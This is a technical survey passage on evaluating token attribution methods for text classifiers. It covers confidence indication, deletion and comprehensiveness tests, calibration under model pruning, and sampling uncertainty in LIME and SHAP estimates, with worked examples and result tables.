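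A rise in confidence also doesn't prove that the removed words were evidence for the other class. When Feng and colleagues cut the question about Tesla down to "did", the model became more confident, although they had removed the substance of the question. Chen and colleagues mention replacing uncertain words with synonyms instead of removing them. That would keep the text natural, but a synonym of "dreadful" would also keep the evidence against the film.

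The identified words mostly make sense. When RoBERTa classified film reviews, words that supported one label, such as "great" for positive and "bad" for negative, were often uncertain words when the model predicted the other label. "Not" and "no" also appeared among the uncertain words but not among the important ones. This supports the idea that models become unsure when a text contains conflicting evidence.

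Models can also be unsure because a text contains hardly any evidence. A review that consists only of "I saw this on Tuesday" might get a probability of 0.55 even though no word lowers the prediction. Uncertain words cannot explain that case, though their absence is informative. A confidence of 0.6 with scores of 0.4 and −0.3 suggests a conflict, while the same confidence with two scores of 0.05 suggests a lack of evidence. The summed distance does not distinguish these cases, because it is 0.2 in both.

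Chen and colleagues also tested whether people could use these explanations. Crowdworkers first guessed the model's label from the highlighted important words. They then saw the label and confidence, and judged whether removing the uncertain words would make the model more confident. They were right more often on the second question than on the first in nine of twelve combinations of model, dataset and attribution method. For BERT on film reviews with Shapley values, they were right 87.5% of the time on the second question and 67.5% on the first. But the two questions are not equally hard. If removing uncertain words nearly always raises confidence, a worker who always answers "yes" to the second question will do very well without understanding the model.

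Of the workers, 71% wanted to see uncertain words as well as important ones. This preference is a reason to display uncertain words, but it measures plausibility. Another approach is to show how the input would have to differ for the model's confidence to change. *Explaining Model Confidence Using Counterfactuals* (2023) tested this in two user studies and found that it helped people understand and trust a model.

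### Does anyone need this if the probability is available?

The obvious objection to confidence indication is that a classifier already outputs its confidence. At best, the regression recovers a number that the developer had before computing any scores and could show to users beside the heatmap.

Some users cannot see a model's token probabilities, because closed models may not reveal them (*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, 2026). Asking the model to state its confidence does not solve the problem. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) compared stated confidence with confidence computed from the logits on eight classification tasks. Across 30 models, the two were only weakly related on individual items. *U-Space* (2026) adds that stated confidence is often too high.

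However, users who cannot see the model's probabilities usually cannot compute attribution scores either, since gradients require its weights and occlusion requires its output probabilities. The property therefore matters mainly when somebody else computes the scores and shows users only a heatmap. Even then, it helps only if the software does not rescale the scores separately for each text. If the software divides every score by the highest one, the top word gets the darkest shade whether the model is 60% or 99% confident. Atanasova and colleagues' 2020 paper itself includes an example with scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

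A better argument is that a heatmap should not exaggerate the evidence. If a barely positive prediction has the same strong scores as a nearly certain one, a reader may trust it too much, even with the probability printed beside it. Sundararajan and colleagues similarly consider completeness clearly desirable when people use the model's output as a number, for example to set insurance premiums, and not just to pick the top label.

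Attribution scores would be most valuable if they contained information that the probability did not. The best evidence that they can comes from Ye and Durrett (2021), *Can Explanations Be Useful for Calibrating Black Box Models?* They trained a RoBERTa model to answer questions about Wikipedia passages, then tested it on three other question-answering datasets. One of them, SQuAD-Adv, adds a misleading sentence to each passage. For every question, they added up the LIME scores separately for each type of word, such as proper nouns in the question. A second model, trained on 500 examples from the new dataset, used these sums to predict whether the answer was correct. The table shows how often such predictions were right.

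| Information used | SQuAD-Adv | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer | 62.6% | 67.0% | 63.1% |
| Top five probabilities, text lengths and word types | 63.6% | 71.2% | 64.7% |
| The same, plus LIME scores | 70.3% | 72.0% | 65.7% |

Comparing the last two rows shows that the LIME scores added 6.7 points on SQuAD-Adv but only about 1 point on the other two datasets. When the system answered only the quarter of SQuAD-Adv questions with the highest confidence, its average F1 was 92.3 with the LIME scores, 82.9 without them and 72.4 with the probability alone. Ye and Durrett found that answers were more reliable when the model gave a lot of weight to certain words in the question, such as proper nouns.

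This supports using attribution scores to judge a prediction, but confidence indication would not detect the advantage. It adds up the scores over all tokens, so it loses the difference between a proper noun in the question and a word in the misleading sentence. It also rewards scores for matching the model's probability, even when the model is confidently wrong. Ye and Durrett's results are closer to the older idea of certainty. *Properties of Explanations* gives the example of two patients, each with a 4% predicted cancer risk, and asks whether the model is equally certain about both.

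## Which attribution methods score well, and do faithfulness and confidence go together?

Most comparisons of attribution methods measure faithfulness but not confidence. In 2020, Atanasova and colleagues measured both on the same models. They trained a convolutional network, an LSTM and BERT on three datasets: the sentence pairs of e-SNLI, long film reviews, and tweets with positive, negative or neutral sentiment. They trained each model with five random seeds and averaged the results.

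They explained each model with nine attribution variants. Three were sampled Shapley values, LIME and occlusion. The other six were the mean and L2 norm versions of three gradient scores: the plain gradient, input times gradient, and guided backpropagation, which lets only non-negative gradients pass back through ReLU units. They used random scores as the baseline.

Their deletion test masks 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% of the tokens, highest score first, and measures the classifier's F1 each time. The result is the area under that curve, on a scale where 50 corresponds to an average F1 of 0.50. Lower is better, because F1 should fall early if the scores are faithful. The confidence error is the average error of a regression that predicts the model's confidence from the scores, after up-sampling the rarer confidence levels. These are the results for BERT on tweets:

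| Method | Deletion area | Confidence error |
|---|---|---|
| Input times gradient, L2 norm | 37.04 | 0.252 |
| Gradient, mean | 39.20 | 0.248 |
| Guided backpropagation, L2 norm | 39.26 | 0.261 |
| Gradient, L2 norm | 39.29 | 0.255 |
| LIME | 42.17 | 0.232 |
| Occlusion | 52.23 | 0.247 |
| Shapley sampling | 52.99 | 0.169 |
| Input times gradient, mean | 55.52 | 0.237 |
| Random | 56.45 | 0.260 |
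| Guided backpropagation, mean | 57.56 | 0.237 |

Ranking the methods by confidence nearly reverses their ranking by deletion. Input times gradient with the norm is best on deletion but barely beats random scores on confidence, while Shapley sampling is best on confidence but only slightly better than random on deletion. Across the nine variants, the rank correlation between deletion and confidence is −0.68. It lies between −0.6 and −0.9 for all three architectures on tweets and sentence pairs. On film reviews it is −0.57 for the convolutional network but about zero for BERT.

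Input times gradient offers the cleanest comparison, because its two versions start from the same gradients and combine the numbers for each token differently, one by taking the mean and the other the norm. For the convolutional network on tweets, the mean gives the lowest confidence error of all nine variants, 0.135, but a deletion area of 64.45. The norm gives a higher confidence error, 0.248, but a better deletion area, 35.86. The choice between mean and norm can therefore determine which of the two tests the method does well on.

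Atanasova and colleagues expected Shapley sampling, LIME and occlusion to do well on confidence, because these methods compute scores from changes in the model's confidence. Shapley sampling did best, probably because it was the only method in the study that is complete apart from sampling error. Even so, its error of 0.169 is large, given that confidence can only range from 0.33 to 1.

"A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification" concludes that gradient methods work best overall. When scores were averaged over the five properties it measures, a gradient method came first or second for every model and dataset. Gradient methods also take little computation. For BERT on tweets, Shapley sampling needed about 260 times as much computation as input times gradient.

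### How secure is the reversal?

The differences in confidence error between methods depend on up-sampling. Without it, the error for BERT on tweets is 0.073 for Shapley sampling, 0.092 for random scores, and between 0.084 and 0.086 for the other methods. These gaps are small because BERT is nearly always confident. With up-sampling, the error for Shapley sampling is 0.063 lower than for LIME, but it varied a lot between seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.052.

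The deletion results raise more doubts. The printed formula takes the area under the *drop* in performance, so higher values would be better, but the caption of the results table describes lower values as better. The numbers support the caption. BERT's F1 on tweets was 0.78, and untrained models got 0.17, so the largest possible drop is about 0.6. An area of 56.45 under the drop would mean that masking a random tenth of the words, about two per tweet, removed nearly all of the model's performance. That is implausible, so the area must be under the F1 curve itself. Dhaini and colleagues, who include this metric in their toolkit, also treat lower as better.

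Random scores and Shapley sampling have the same result for BERT on e-SNLI, 56.05 with a standard deviation of 0.71. A copying error seems more likely than a coincidence.

On long film reviews, the advantage of the gradient norms disappears. With BERT, their deletion areas are between 49.05 and 50.22, and random scores get 49.26. LIME, Shapley sampling, occlusion and the mean versions of input times gradient and guided backpropagation do much worse than random, with areas from 59 to 69. A ranking unrelated to the model should do about as well as a random one, so these scores may contain information that the test uses in reverse. All five methods produce signed scores, so a mistake in handling signs or classes could cause this. But the results also vary widely between seeds, and the table has only one random result per dataset for all three architectures.

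In Zhou and Shah's results on short film reviews, the gradient norm came last on comprehensiveness, which also counts against it. We expect signed scores to do better on that metric, because the norm also gives high scores to words that are evidence against the predicted class.

Using F1 may also distort the comparison. F1 depends on the correct labels, which Jacovi and Goldberg wanted to keep out of faithfulness tests. If a classifier gets a tweet wrong because of one misleading word, a faithful method will rank that word first. Masking the word may correct the prediction, which raises F1 and makes the method look worse.

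### Order against size

Whatever the cause of these particular numbers, the two tests can disagree because they use different parts of an explanation. A deletion test uses only the order of the scores. If g is any increasing function, then

deletion result for (s₁, …, sₙ) = deletion result for (g(s₁), …, g(sₙ))

and g may differ from one text to the next. One could multiply the scores by ten for one review and divide them by ten for another without affecting the test.

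Confidence indication uses the sizes of the scores but not their positions. With two classes, it depends only on the distance, which is a sum over the tokens, so shuffling the scores among the tokens doesn't change the result. With three or more classes, every class's scores must be shuffled the same way for the result to stay the same, because the method takes the largest and smallest difference for each token before adding them up.

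It is easy to build explanations that pass one test and fail the other. For example, a classifier might score two three-word reviews by starting from a probability of 0.5 for "positive" and adding a fixed amount for each word. The words add 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05 in the first review, for a total of 0.9, and 0.07, 0.02 and 0.01 in the second, for a total of 0.6. Each word's contribution to "negative" is the same number with a minus sign. The table compares the true contributions with two altered explanations.

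| Explanation | Scores, first review | Scores, second review | Comprehensiveness | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True contributions | 0.25, 0.10, 0.05 | 0.07, 0.02, 0.01 | 0.33 and 0.09 | 0.8 and 0.2 |
| Ranks only | 1, 2/3, 1/3 | 1, 2/3, 1/3 | 0.33 and 0.09 | 4 and 4 |
| Reversed scores | 0.05, 0.10, 0.25 | 0.01, 0.02, 0.07 | 0.20 and 0.05 | 0.8 and 0.2 |

The ranks get the best possible comprehensiveness on both reviews, but their distance is 4 each time, so they don't show which prediction was more confident. The reversed scores show the confidence exactly but have the lowest possible comprehensiveness. The true contributions do well on both tests, so a method doesn't have to sacrifice one property for the other.

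*DeepFaith* (Guo, Ding and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction between scores and rankings. Its saliency explanations give each token a score, while its permutation explanations only rank the tokens. Sorting the scores gives a ranking, but the scores can't be recovered from the ranking. One can replace a ranking of n tokens with evenly spaced scores from 1 down to 1/n, as in the table above, but these add up to (n + 1)/2 for every text of that length.

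Faithfulness metrics that use the sizes of scores are closer to confidence indication, though only some, such as infidelity, depend on the overall scale. When the infidelity test removes every token at once, the error it squares is the amount by which the scores deviate from completeness. Sarpong and Commey list this check as a separate measure of faithfulness, and complete methods pass it trivially. The reversed scores do as well on it as the true ones, so a useful test also has to remove single words or small groups.

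Correlation metrics usually ignore the scale of attribution scores, and Guo and colleagues rewrite even infidelity as a correlation between predicted and observed effects within one text. A method could do very well on such a metric while giving equally large scores for a near-certain prediction and for one that is close to a guess.

### Why later rankings disagree

Later studies differ on which method is best. DecompX did best on the longer Yelp reviews in Edin and colleagues' study, but seemed to do worse than LIME and integrated gradients on SNLI. Both datasets are for classification and the models had similar architectures, so the task alone may change the ranking.

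One difference from the 2020 study is how missing words were replaced. Edin and colleagues used mask tokens both in the deletion test and in computing the scores for LIME, occlusion, KernelSHAP and integrated gradients. Atanasova and colleagues used mask tokens in the test but zeros in computing occlusion scores. A model can react quite differently to these two replacements, as Hase and colleagues found with BERT, so a method has an advantage when its scores are computed with the same kind of replacement as the test uses.

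*Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework* (Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2024) compares Shapley values, attention weights and integrated gradients on SNLI and FEVER. Its version of comprehensiveness counts how often the predicted class changes and ignores other changes in probability. Attention was the best of the three for BERT, and Shapley values were best for BART, an encoder-decoder transformer. Integrated gradients were generally weaker. No method consistently scored best on sufficiency.

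Attention's success is surprising given the dispute about whether it explains anything. Sun and colleagues used the weights from the most important attention head in the last layer instead of averaging over all heads, so their result may not apply to attention scores computed in the usual way. Their paper is also inconsistent about sufficiency. The formula gives 1 when the prediction does not change, which makes higher values better, but the captions describe lower values as better.

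In the same study, Sun and colleagues tested explanations that score pairs of tokens or pairs of longer phrases, such as a phrase in a claim and a phrase in the evidence for it. They removed or kept the same number of tokens for every type of explanation to make the comparison fair. Scores for single tokens had the highest comprehensiveness in seven of twelve comparisons, and token pairs had the highest in the other five. Phrase pairs had the best sufficiency in seven. Sun and colleagues suggest that whole phrases preserve more meaning on their own but include words that hardly affect the prediction. The best type of explanation therefore also depends on whether the test removes words or keeps them.

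Dhaini and colleagues ran eight methods on film reviews with XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual transformer, and found yet another winner in DeepLIFT, which had the best overall faithfulness. SHAP agreed best with human annotation, and integrated gradients concentrated its scores on the fewest words. DeepLIFT's lead came mainly from the soft metrics of Zhao and Aletras, which can reward high scores on every token, so the lead is weak evidence that DeepLIFT identified the words the model relied on.

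*DeepFaith* reports the broadest success. Guo and colleagues trained a neural network to produce explanations, and it had the best overall result on ten faithfulness metrics across 12 tasks with images, text and tables. For training data, they collected explanations from existing methods, discarded near-duplicates, and kept only those above a threshold on all ten metrics. They also trained the network directly to make its scores correlate with the effects of removing parts of the input. A network trained this way should do well on those ten metrics, so the result shows that the training worked. Showing that its explanations are more faithful would require a test that played no part in training, such as one with planted words.

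Guo and colleagues also prove that scores which are optimal on their size-based metrics produce a ranking that is optimal on the other metrics, but the proof assumes that such scores exist. They cannot exist for the four-word "or" model of Edin and colleagues, because no ranking is best for both deletion and insertion. Shanklin and colleagues show that infidelity can also conflict with comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Some disagreement between published rankings is therefore unavoidable, even if every study is free of errors.

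No two of these studies used the same methods, models and test, so counting how often each method came first would not be very informative. LIME and Shapley values have done reasonably well in several tests that record probabilities or flipped predictions, but they require a lot of computation. To choose a method for a particular model, a developer has to compare the candidates on that model, and should use the same replacement for missing words when computing the scores and running the test.

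### Do faithfulness and calibration move together?

A related question is whether a better-calibrated model, one whose probabilities are closer to how often it is right, also gets more faithful explanations.

Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Go Breaking My LLM*, studied faithfulness and confidence while pruning language models (removing parts to save memory and computation). They used two Llama models, two Qwen models and Mistral, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, on eight multiple-choice tasks. They removed up to 16 attention layers one at a time, starting with those that changed their input least. After each removal, they measured the comprehensiveness and sufficiency of LIME and KernelSHAP on 200 texts per task.

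They measured calibration with the expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts predictions into ten bins by confidence and computes

ECE = Σ (share of predictions in the bin) · | accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin |

Suppose 60 of 100 predictions have an average confidence of 0.95 and an accuracy of 0.90, and the other 40 have an average confidence of 0.65 and an accuracy of 0.55. The ECE, for which lower is better, is then 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.07.

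By Tropeano and colleagues' count, pruning made explanations less faithful in 67 of 80 combinations of model, task and attribution method, and worsened calibration in 31 of 40 combinations of model and task. Accuracy was a poor predictor of either faithfulness or calibration. The table shows LIME's results on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions.

| Layers removed | Llama-3 accuracy | Llama-3 comprehensiveness | Llama-3 sufficiency | Llama-2 accuracy | Llama-2 comprehensiveness | Llama-2 sufficiency |
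|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.821 | 0.384 | 0.127 | 0.777 | 0.282 | 0.092 |
| 1 | 0.820 | 0.088 | 0.349 | 0.777 | 0.267 | 0.105 |
| 4 | 0.822 | 0.342 | 0.125 | 0.779 | 0.294 | 0.104 |
| 8 | 0.823 | 0.336 | 0.116 | 0.765 | 0.112 | 0.072 |
| 12 | 0.800 | 0.333 | 0.123 | 0.747 | 0.076 | 0.048 |

Removing eight layers from Llama-2 lowered its accuracy by about one point but cut its comprehensiveness by more than half. The Llama-3 results are harder to believe, because removing a single layer cut comprehensiveness from 0.384 to 0.088 and removing three more restored most of it. Smaller dips occurred at the same point on several other tasks, which suggests a problem with that run or with the metric.

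Each removal creates a new model, so these comparisons are between different models, and Tropeano and colleagues did not normalize the scores. Without normalization, comprehensiveness depends directly on confidence. Suppose the logit for "yes" exceeds the logit for "no" by 4, and removing the top words makes them equal. The probability of "yes" falls from 0.98 to 0.5, a drop of 0.48. If we divide all the logits by 4, as temperature scaling might, the model still makes the same predictions from the same words and the explanation is unchanged, but the probability falls from 0.73 to 0.5, a drop of only 0.23.

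If the original model was overconfident, the same division would improve its calibration. The two measures can thus move in opposite directions without any change in how the model reasons. Something like this may have happened with the Qwen models. Their explanations scored as less faithful in all 32 combinations, but their calibration got worse in only 9 of 16 and improved on sentiment tasks. Tropeano and colleagues suggest that pruning lowered Qwen's confidence along with its accuracy, which narrowed the gap between them. They also note that lower confidence tends to reduce both comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Sufficiency often fell, which counts as an improvement, so part of the apparent loss of faithfulness may be a loss of confidence.

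Brom and Weigang (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, cite the pruning study as evidence that faithfulness and calibration vary independently. This claim goes somewhat further than the experiment, which compares each with accuracy but doesn't compare them with each other. The Qwen results do show that the two can diverge, at least on these metrics.

Brom and Weigang compared confidence and faithfulness for individual decisions in two families of models, Laya and Jev, which take a text, a question and a list of options, and return a probability for each option. Confidence was a good guide to correctness. A randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one between 80% and 96% of the time, depending on the test. But the rank correlation between a decision's confidence and the faithfulness of its explanation was always between -0.38 and 0.38. A developer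 who shows users heatmaps only for confident predictions will therefore filter out many wrong answers, but not many unfaithful explanations.

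## How certain are the token scores themselves?

Running KernelSHAP twice on the same model and review can produce two different heatmaps. A developer who sees only one heatmap can't tell which differences between words would reappear in a second run. Scores also vary for other reasons, most of which are not errors.

| Source of variation | What changes | What the variation means |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | The variants that LIME draws, or the orders in Shapley sampling | An error of estimation, which shrinks with more samples |
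| Baseline | What stands for an absent word | The scores answer different questions |
| Wording | The text | The model may process the new text differently |
| Training seed | The model | The scores describe different models |

Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, show how much the baseline matters even without sampling. Their toy hiring model is another "and" model, which outputs 1 if an applicant is male and good at lifting. They compute exact Shapley values for a man who lifts well. If the baseline is a random applicant from a pool that is 90% male and 50% good lifters, being male scores 0.05 and lifting scores 0.45. Being male scores low because most of the pool is already male. If all four combinations of the two features are equally likely, each feature scores 0.375. More computation would not bring the two sets of scores closer together.

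Sarpong and Commey regard dependence on the baseline as a failure only if researchers leave their baseline unstated or present their scores as the only correct ones. They cite a case in which switching integrated gradients from a zero baseline to an average baseline changed the sign of most features' scores.

Changes in wording are harder to classify, because faithful scores should change if the model processes a synonym differently. Sakib and colleagues replaced about one word in five with a synonym and found that the similarity of BERT's SHAP scores fell by 10% to 14%. But they measured similarity between different texts with the same label, so the result doesn't show how much the explanation of any one text changed. They also allowed only 100 evaluations per text, which leaves a lot of sampling error.

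A new training seed produces a new model, so the two very different scores for "superb" in the example by Hase and colleagues could both be exactly right, each for its own model. The difference between seeds matters to someone who wants to draw conclusions about an architecture or a dataset, but not to someone auditing a single model.

### An interval from repeated samples

Sampling error is the easiest kind of variation to measure. In Shapley value sampling, a token's score is the average of its contributions in N random orders. If the contributions are independent and each has variance σ², the variance of their average is

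(σ² + … + σ²) / N² = σ² / N

The square root of this is the standard error, which we can estimate as s/√N, where s is the standard deviation of the sampled contributions. When N is large, the average is approximately normally distributed, and 95% of a normal distribution lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its centre. This gives the 95% interval that Merrick and Taly use:

average ± 1.96 · s / √N

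In the "or" model with the words "superb" and "brilliant", the word that arrives first adds 1 and the other adds 0. If "superb" arrives first in 54 of 100 random orders, each word's contributions have a standard deviation of 0.50, so the standard error is 0.05.

| Word | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| "superb" | 0.54 | 0.44 to 0.64 |
| "brilliant" | 0.46 | 0.36 to 0.56 |

The intervals overlap, so we can't tell from these samples which word matters more. Here we know the exact scores are both 0.5, but a heatmap of the estimates would shade "superb" darker.

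A more direct check is to compute an interval for the difference between the two scores. In each order the difference is either 1 or −1, with a standard deviation of 1, so the interval is 0.08 ± 0.20, which includes zero. When the intervals for two scores don't overlap, we can tell which score is higher at this level of confidence, and sometimes we can tell even when they do overlap. For example, independent estimates of 0.30 ± 0.07 and 0.18 ± 0.07 have slightly overlapping intervals, but their difference is 0.12 ± 0.10, which excludes zero.

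Halving the width of an interval takes four times as many orders. For a review of 200 tokens, that means about 80,000 runs of the model instead of about 20,000. Each interval also has a 5% chance of missing the exact score, so on average about ten of the 200 will miss.

Merrick and Taly extend the formula to cases where the baseline is random too. Each sample then pairs a random order with a random reference input, and the interval covers both sources of error. In one example, they explain a model's prediction of 210 bicycle rentals for one hour by comparing it with other hours in the data. With 100 reference hours, the time of day scored −10, with an interval from −36 to 15. Whether it was a working day had an interval from −1 to 12. With the full test set, these intervals shrank to 0.0 to 5.1 and 0.6 to 2.0. The first estimate for the time of day probably had the wrong sign, and even with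 the full test set, it was unclear which feature mattered more.

The average can also hide a large effect. The time of day had a small average score because its positive and negative scores cancelled out, but it had the largest absolute score of any feature in over 60% of comparisons with a single reference hour. More samples would narrow the interval around the average but would not reduce the spread of the scores, which reflects real differences between the reference hours.

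Madaan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty in Additive Feature Attribution methods*, explained each input 100 times and found almost no relationship between how high a feature's score was and how uncertain it was. The average correlation was 0.13 on medical records and 0.01 on artificial data. Some inputs got nearly the same explanation every time while others did not, so one overall figure for a method's uncertainty can be misleading for a particular input.

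### Bootstrap intervals

The bootstrap replaces the formula with resampling. We draw 100 orders at random with replacement from the 100 in the "or" example, so some appear several times and others not at all. We then recalculate the score of "superb". If we do this a thousand times, the middle 95% of the results run from about 0.44 to 0.64, as before. The bootstrap also works for quantities whose standard error has no simple formula, such as a word's rank.

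Schwab and Karlen (2019), in *CXPlain*, apply the idea to an explainer, a second model that learns to predict attribution scores. For each training example, they mask one feature at a time and record how much the original model's error grows. The explainer learns to predict each feature's share of the total growth. To get intervals, they proceed as follows:

1. Draw a new training set of the same size, with replacement, from the original one.
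2. Train an explainer on it.
3. Repeat this M times to get M explainers.
4. Use the median of their scores as the attribution score, and the 5% and 95% quantiles as the ends of a 90% interval.

A test on images of handwritten digits compared the width of each pixel's interval with the error in its rank. The correct rank came from masking the pixel and measuring the change in the classifier's output. Pixels with wider intervals tended to have larger errors, even with only five explainers, and the relationship was stronger with 100. This is evidence that the intervals show where the explainer is unreliable. However, the classifier being explained stays the same, so the intervals do not cover differences between classifiers trained with different seeds. The test also measures how well the explainer imitates single-pixel masking, which, like occlusion, has trouble with interactions between inputs.

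### Bayesian versions of LIME and SHAP

LIME and KernelSHAP both fit a linear model to the outputs for many altered inputs. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*, turn this fit into a Bayesian regression. They assume that

f(z) = φ₁z₁ + … + φₙzₙ + ε, where ε has variance σ² / π(z)

The φs are the attribution scores, z records which features are present, and π(z) is the variant's weight. The error term ε is the gap between the linear explanation and the model's output, and the assumption allows larger gaps for variants with less weight. With a broad prior, the regression gives a probability distribution for each score, centred on the score that ordinary LIME or KernelSHAP would give. The middle 95% of this distribution is the 95% credible interval.

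Slack and colleagues checked how often 95% intervals computed from 100 variants contained the scores computed from 10,000. Depending on the dataset, 91.4% to 97.2% of the intervals did for LIME, and 87.9% to 98.4% did for KernelSHAP. The data were tables and images, so these figures may not hold for long texts, where 100 variants cover a much smaller share of the possible word combinations.

The same regression can estimate how many more variants a user needs. After S initial variants, the number still to draw is

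G = 4s² / [ π̄ · (W / 1.96)² ] − S

Here s² is the weighted mean squared error of the linear fit, π̄ is the average weight and W is the precision the user wants. The 4 arises because each feature is present in half of the variants, and a variable that is 0 or 1 with equal probability has a variance of 1/4. Slack and colleagues describe W as the full width of the interval, but in their derivation it equals 1.96 standard deviations, which is half the width.

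If 200 initial variants give s² = 0.05 and π̄ = 0.5, and the user wants scores to within ± 0.05, the formula gives a total of about 615 variants, so the user needs 415 more. For ± 0.025, the total is about 2,460. On images of the digit 4, the estimated number of variants ranged from 200 to 5,000 for the least demanding precision and up to 20,000 for stricter ones. Using the same number of variants for every input therefore wastes computation on some inputs and leaves the scores for others unreliable.

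Slack and colleagues also reduce the number of model runs needed by favouring variants whose outputs the current fit predicts with the most uncertainty, instead of choosing variants purely at random. On photographs of French bulldogs, explanations stabilised after a couple of hundred runs, compared with over 1,000 for random variants.

### Sampled Shapley values on text

In *Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification*, Yang, Yin and colleagues (2023) directly measured how much token scores vary with the random seed. They explained BERT's predictions for 500 Yelp reviews and 500 sentence pairs from MNLI, a dataset similar to SNLI, and repeated each explanation with five seeds. The table shows the average rank correlation between two runs, how many of the top five tokens they shared, and the time per text.

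| Method | Yelp, rank correlation | Yelp, shared top five | Yelp, seconds | MNLI, rank correlation | MNLI, shared top five | MNLI, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP, 25 samples | 0.04 | 0.43 | 1.9 | 0.06 | 0.97 | 0.3 |
| KernelSHAP, 200 samples | 0.16 | 1.09 | 3.5 | 0.24 | 1.79 | 2.0 |
| KernelSHAP, 2,000 samples | 0.37 | 2.45 | 33.4 | 0.52 | 3.19 | 20.4 |
| KernelSHAP, 8,000 samples | 0.63 | 3.73 | 123.3 | 0.76 | 4.08 | 89.5 |
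| Shapley sampling, 25 orders | 0.84 | 3.41 | 183.7 | 0.75 | 3.54 | 128.1 |

With 200 samples, a number that earlier studies often used, two runs on a Yelp review shared only about one of their top five tokens. Shapley sampling looks much better with 25 orders, but it was the slowest because each order requires about one model run per token.

Rankings were less stable for longer texts, and stability had already fallen considerably at 20 tokens. Yang and colleagues suggest that single words and short phrases can have a large effect on the output, and that a small sample misses many of the important combinations. They also warn against judging stability by the squared difference between scores, which is tiny whenever all the scores are tiny. With 25 samples on Yelp, this difference rounded to 0.00 although the rankings were almost unrelated.

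Their remedy is an amortized estimator, a second model trained to predict the scores, as in *CXPlain*. Most of the computation happens before anyone asks for an explanation. They computed Shapley values from 25 orders for thousands of texts and trained a BERT model to predict them from the text alone. This model explains a new text in under 50 milliseconds and returns the same scores every time.

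Stable scores are not necessarily accurate. The estimator's rank correlation with the 25-order Shapley values was 0.61 on Yelp and 0.42 on MNLI, compared with 0.51 and 0.60 for KernelSHAP with 2,000 samples. The estimator was far faster on both datasets. When Yang and colleagues trained it five times on the same data, the correlation between the resulting estimators was only 0.76 on Yelp and 0.77 on MNLI. Much of the randomness now comes from training the estimator rather than from computing each explanation, so a user with only one estimator cannot see it.

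A compromise is to start from the estimator's prediction and refine it with a few random orders. On Yelp, two random orders alone gave a correlation of 0.52 with the 25-order values, and starting from the estimator's prediction raised this to 0.64. With five orders, the gain was only 0.02.

### Does the model's uncertainty predict a bad explanation?

Repeating an explanation many times takes a lot of computation, so it helps to know in advance which inputs need it. Mikriukov, Montavon and Höhne (2026), in *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, propose identifying them by epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a model's limited knowledge of similar inputs. They measure it by how much several versions of a model disagree. Epistemic uncertainty is different from low confidence. If 100 decision trees all give a class a probability of 0.5, the variance is 0.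 If half give 0.9 and half give 0.1, the average is still 0.5, but the variance is 0.16.

Mikriukov and colleagues used four tables of measurements (of wine, dry beans, rice grains and bacterial proteins) and photographs of tomato leaves, but no text. They added noise to the inputs and used Kendall's rank correlation to measure how closely the ranking of features matched the original. For the main test, they took 500 inputs from each of three tables at ten levels of noise, and kept only the half with the lowest uncertainty.

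| Data | SHAP on random forest, all inputs | SHAP on random forest, less uncertain half | LIME on neural network, all inputs | LIME on neural network, less uncertain half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | 0.740 | 0.777 | 0.747 | 0.725 |
| Dry beans | 0.821 | 0.937 | 0.635 | 0.692 |
| Rice | 0.879 | 0.965 | 0.751 | 0.811 |

Filtering helped for beans and rice but did little for wine, where LIME's explanations became slightly less stable. Mikriukov and colleagues counted a SHAP explanation as stable if its correlation was at least 0.7. In the less uncertain half, 73.5% of explanations were stable for wine, 99.6% for beans and 100% for rice. Among all inputs, the shares were about 64%, 81% and 88% respectively, calculated from the precision and recall they report.

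Stronger noise could explain part of this pattern, because it makes models more uncertain and explanations less stable at the same time. The same concern applies to the tomato leaves, where average uncertainty and average stability had a rank correlation of −1.0 across seven noise levels. That only means that uncertainty rose and stability fell steadily as the noise increased. A separate test on the three tables avoids the problem by sorting inputs by uncertainty before adding noise. At every noise level, the most uncertain third of inputs had clearly the least stable explanations.

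The evidence on faithfulness is weaker. Mikriukov and colleagues replaced the one to five highest-scored features with typical values and measured the squared change in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). The change was larger for inputs with low uncertainty, and they take this as a sign that the explanations were more faithful. But they do not describe replacing random features for comparison. The squared change also depends on the starting prediction. A fall in log-odds from 4 to 0 gives 16, while a fall from 0.5 to 0 gives only 0.25, even if the explanation is perfect. The larger changes may therefore reflect stronger predictions rather than more faithful explanations.

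They also added columns of random noise to the data and retrained the models. SHAP gave these columns a larger share of the total score when uncertainty was high. The explanations might have been worse in these cases, or the models might have been using the noise, in which case faithful scores should show it.

The method is still a plausible way to decide where to use computation on text. But replacing a word is a larger change than adding a little noise to a measurement, so we can't judge from the results on tables how well it would work.

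### Why a narrow interval does not show faithfulness

A method that scores each word by its length would return the same scores on every run, so its intervals would have zero width even though the scores would contain no information about the model. Guided backpropagation, a less extreme example, also uses no random sampling, and it failed the random-weights check on images.

A method that uses the model can also give the same wrong scores on every run. Occlusion, for example, always gives both words of the "or" model a score of 0. Integrated gradients with too few steps differs from the exact integral by the same amount each time, so repeating the calculation does not reveal the error.

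Slack and colleagues similarly prove that, as their own method samples more variants, the uncertainty of the scores goes to zero but the gap between the linear explanation and the model remains. With the weights used earlier for the "or" model, LIME's scores settle at 0.2 each as the number of variants grows. The fitted line then predicts 0.67 for the empty text, where the model outputs 0. Their method reports the size of this gap separately from the uncertainty, and a user should look at both.

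### What to report with a deletion score

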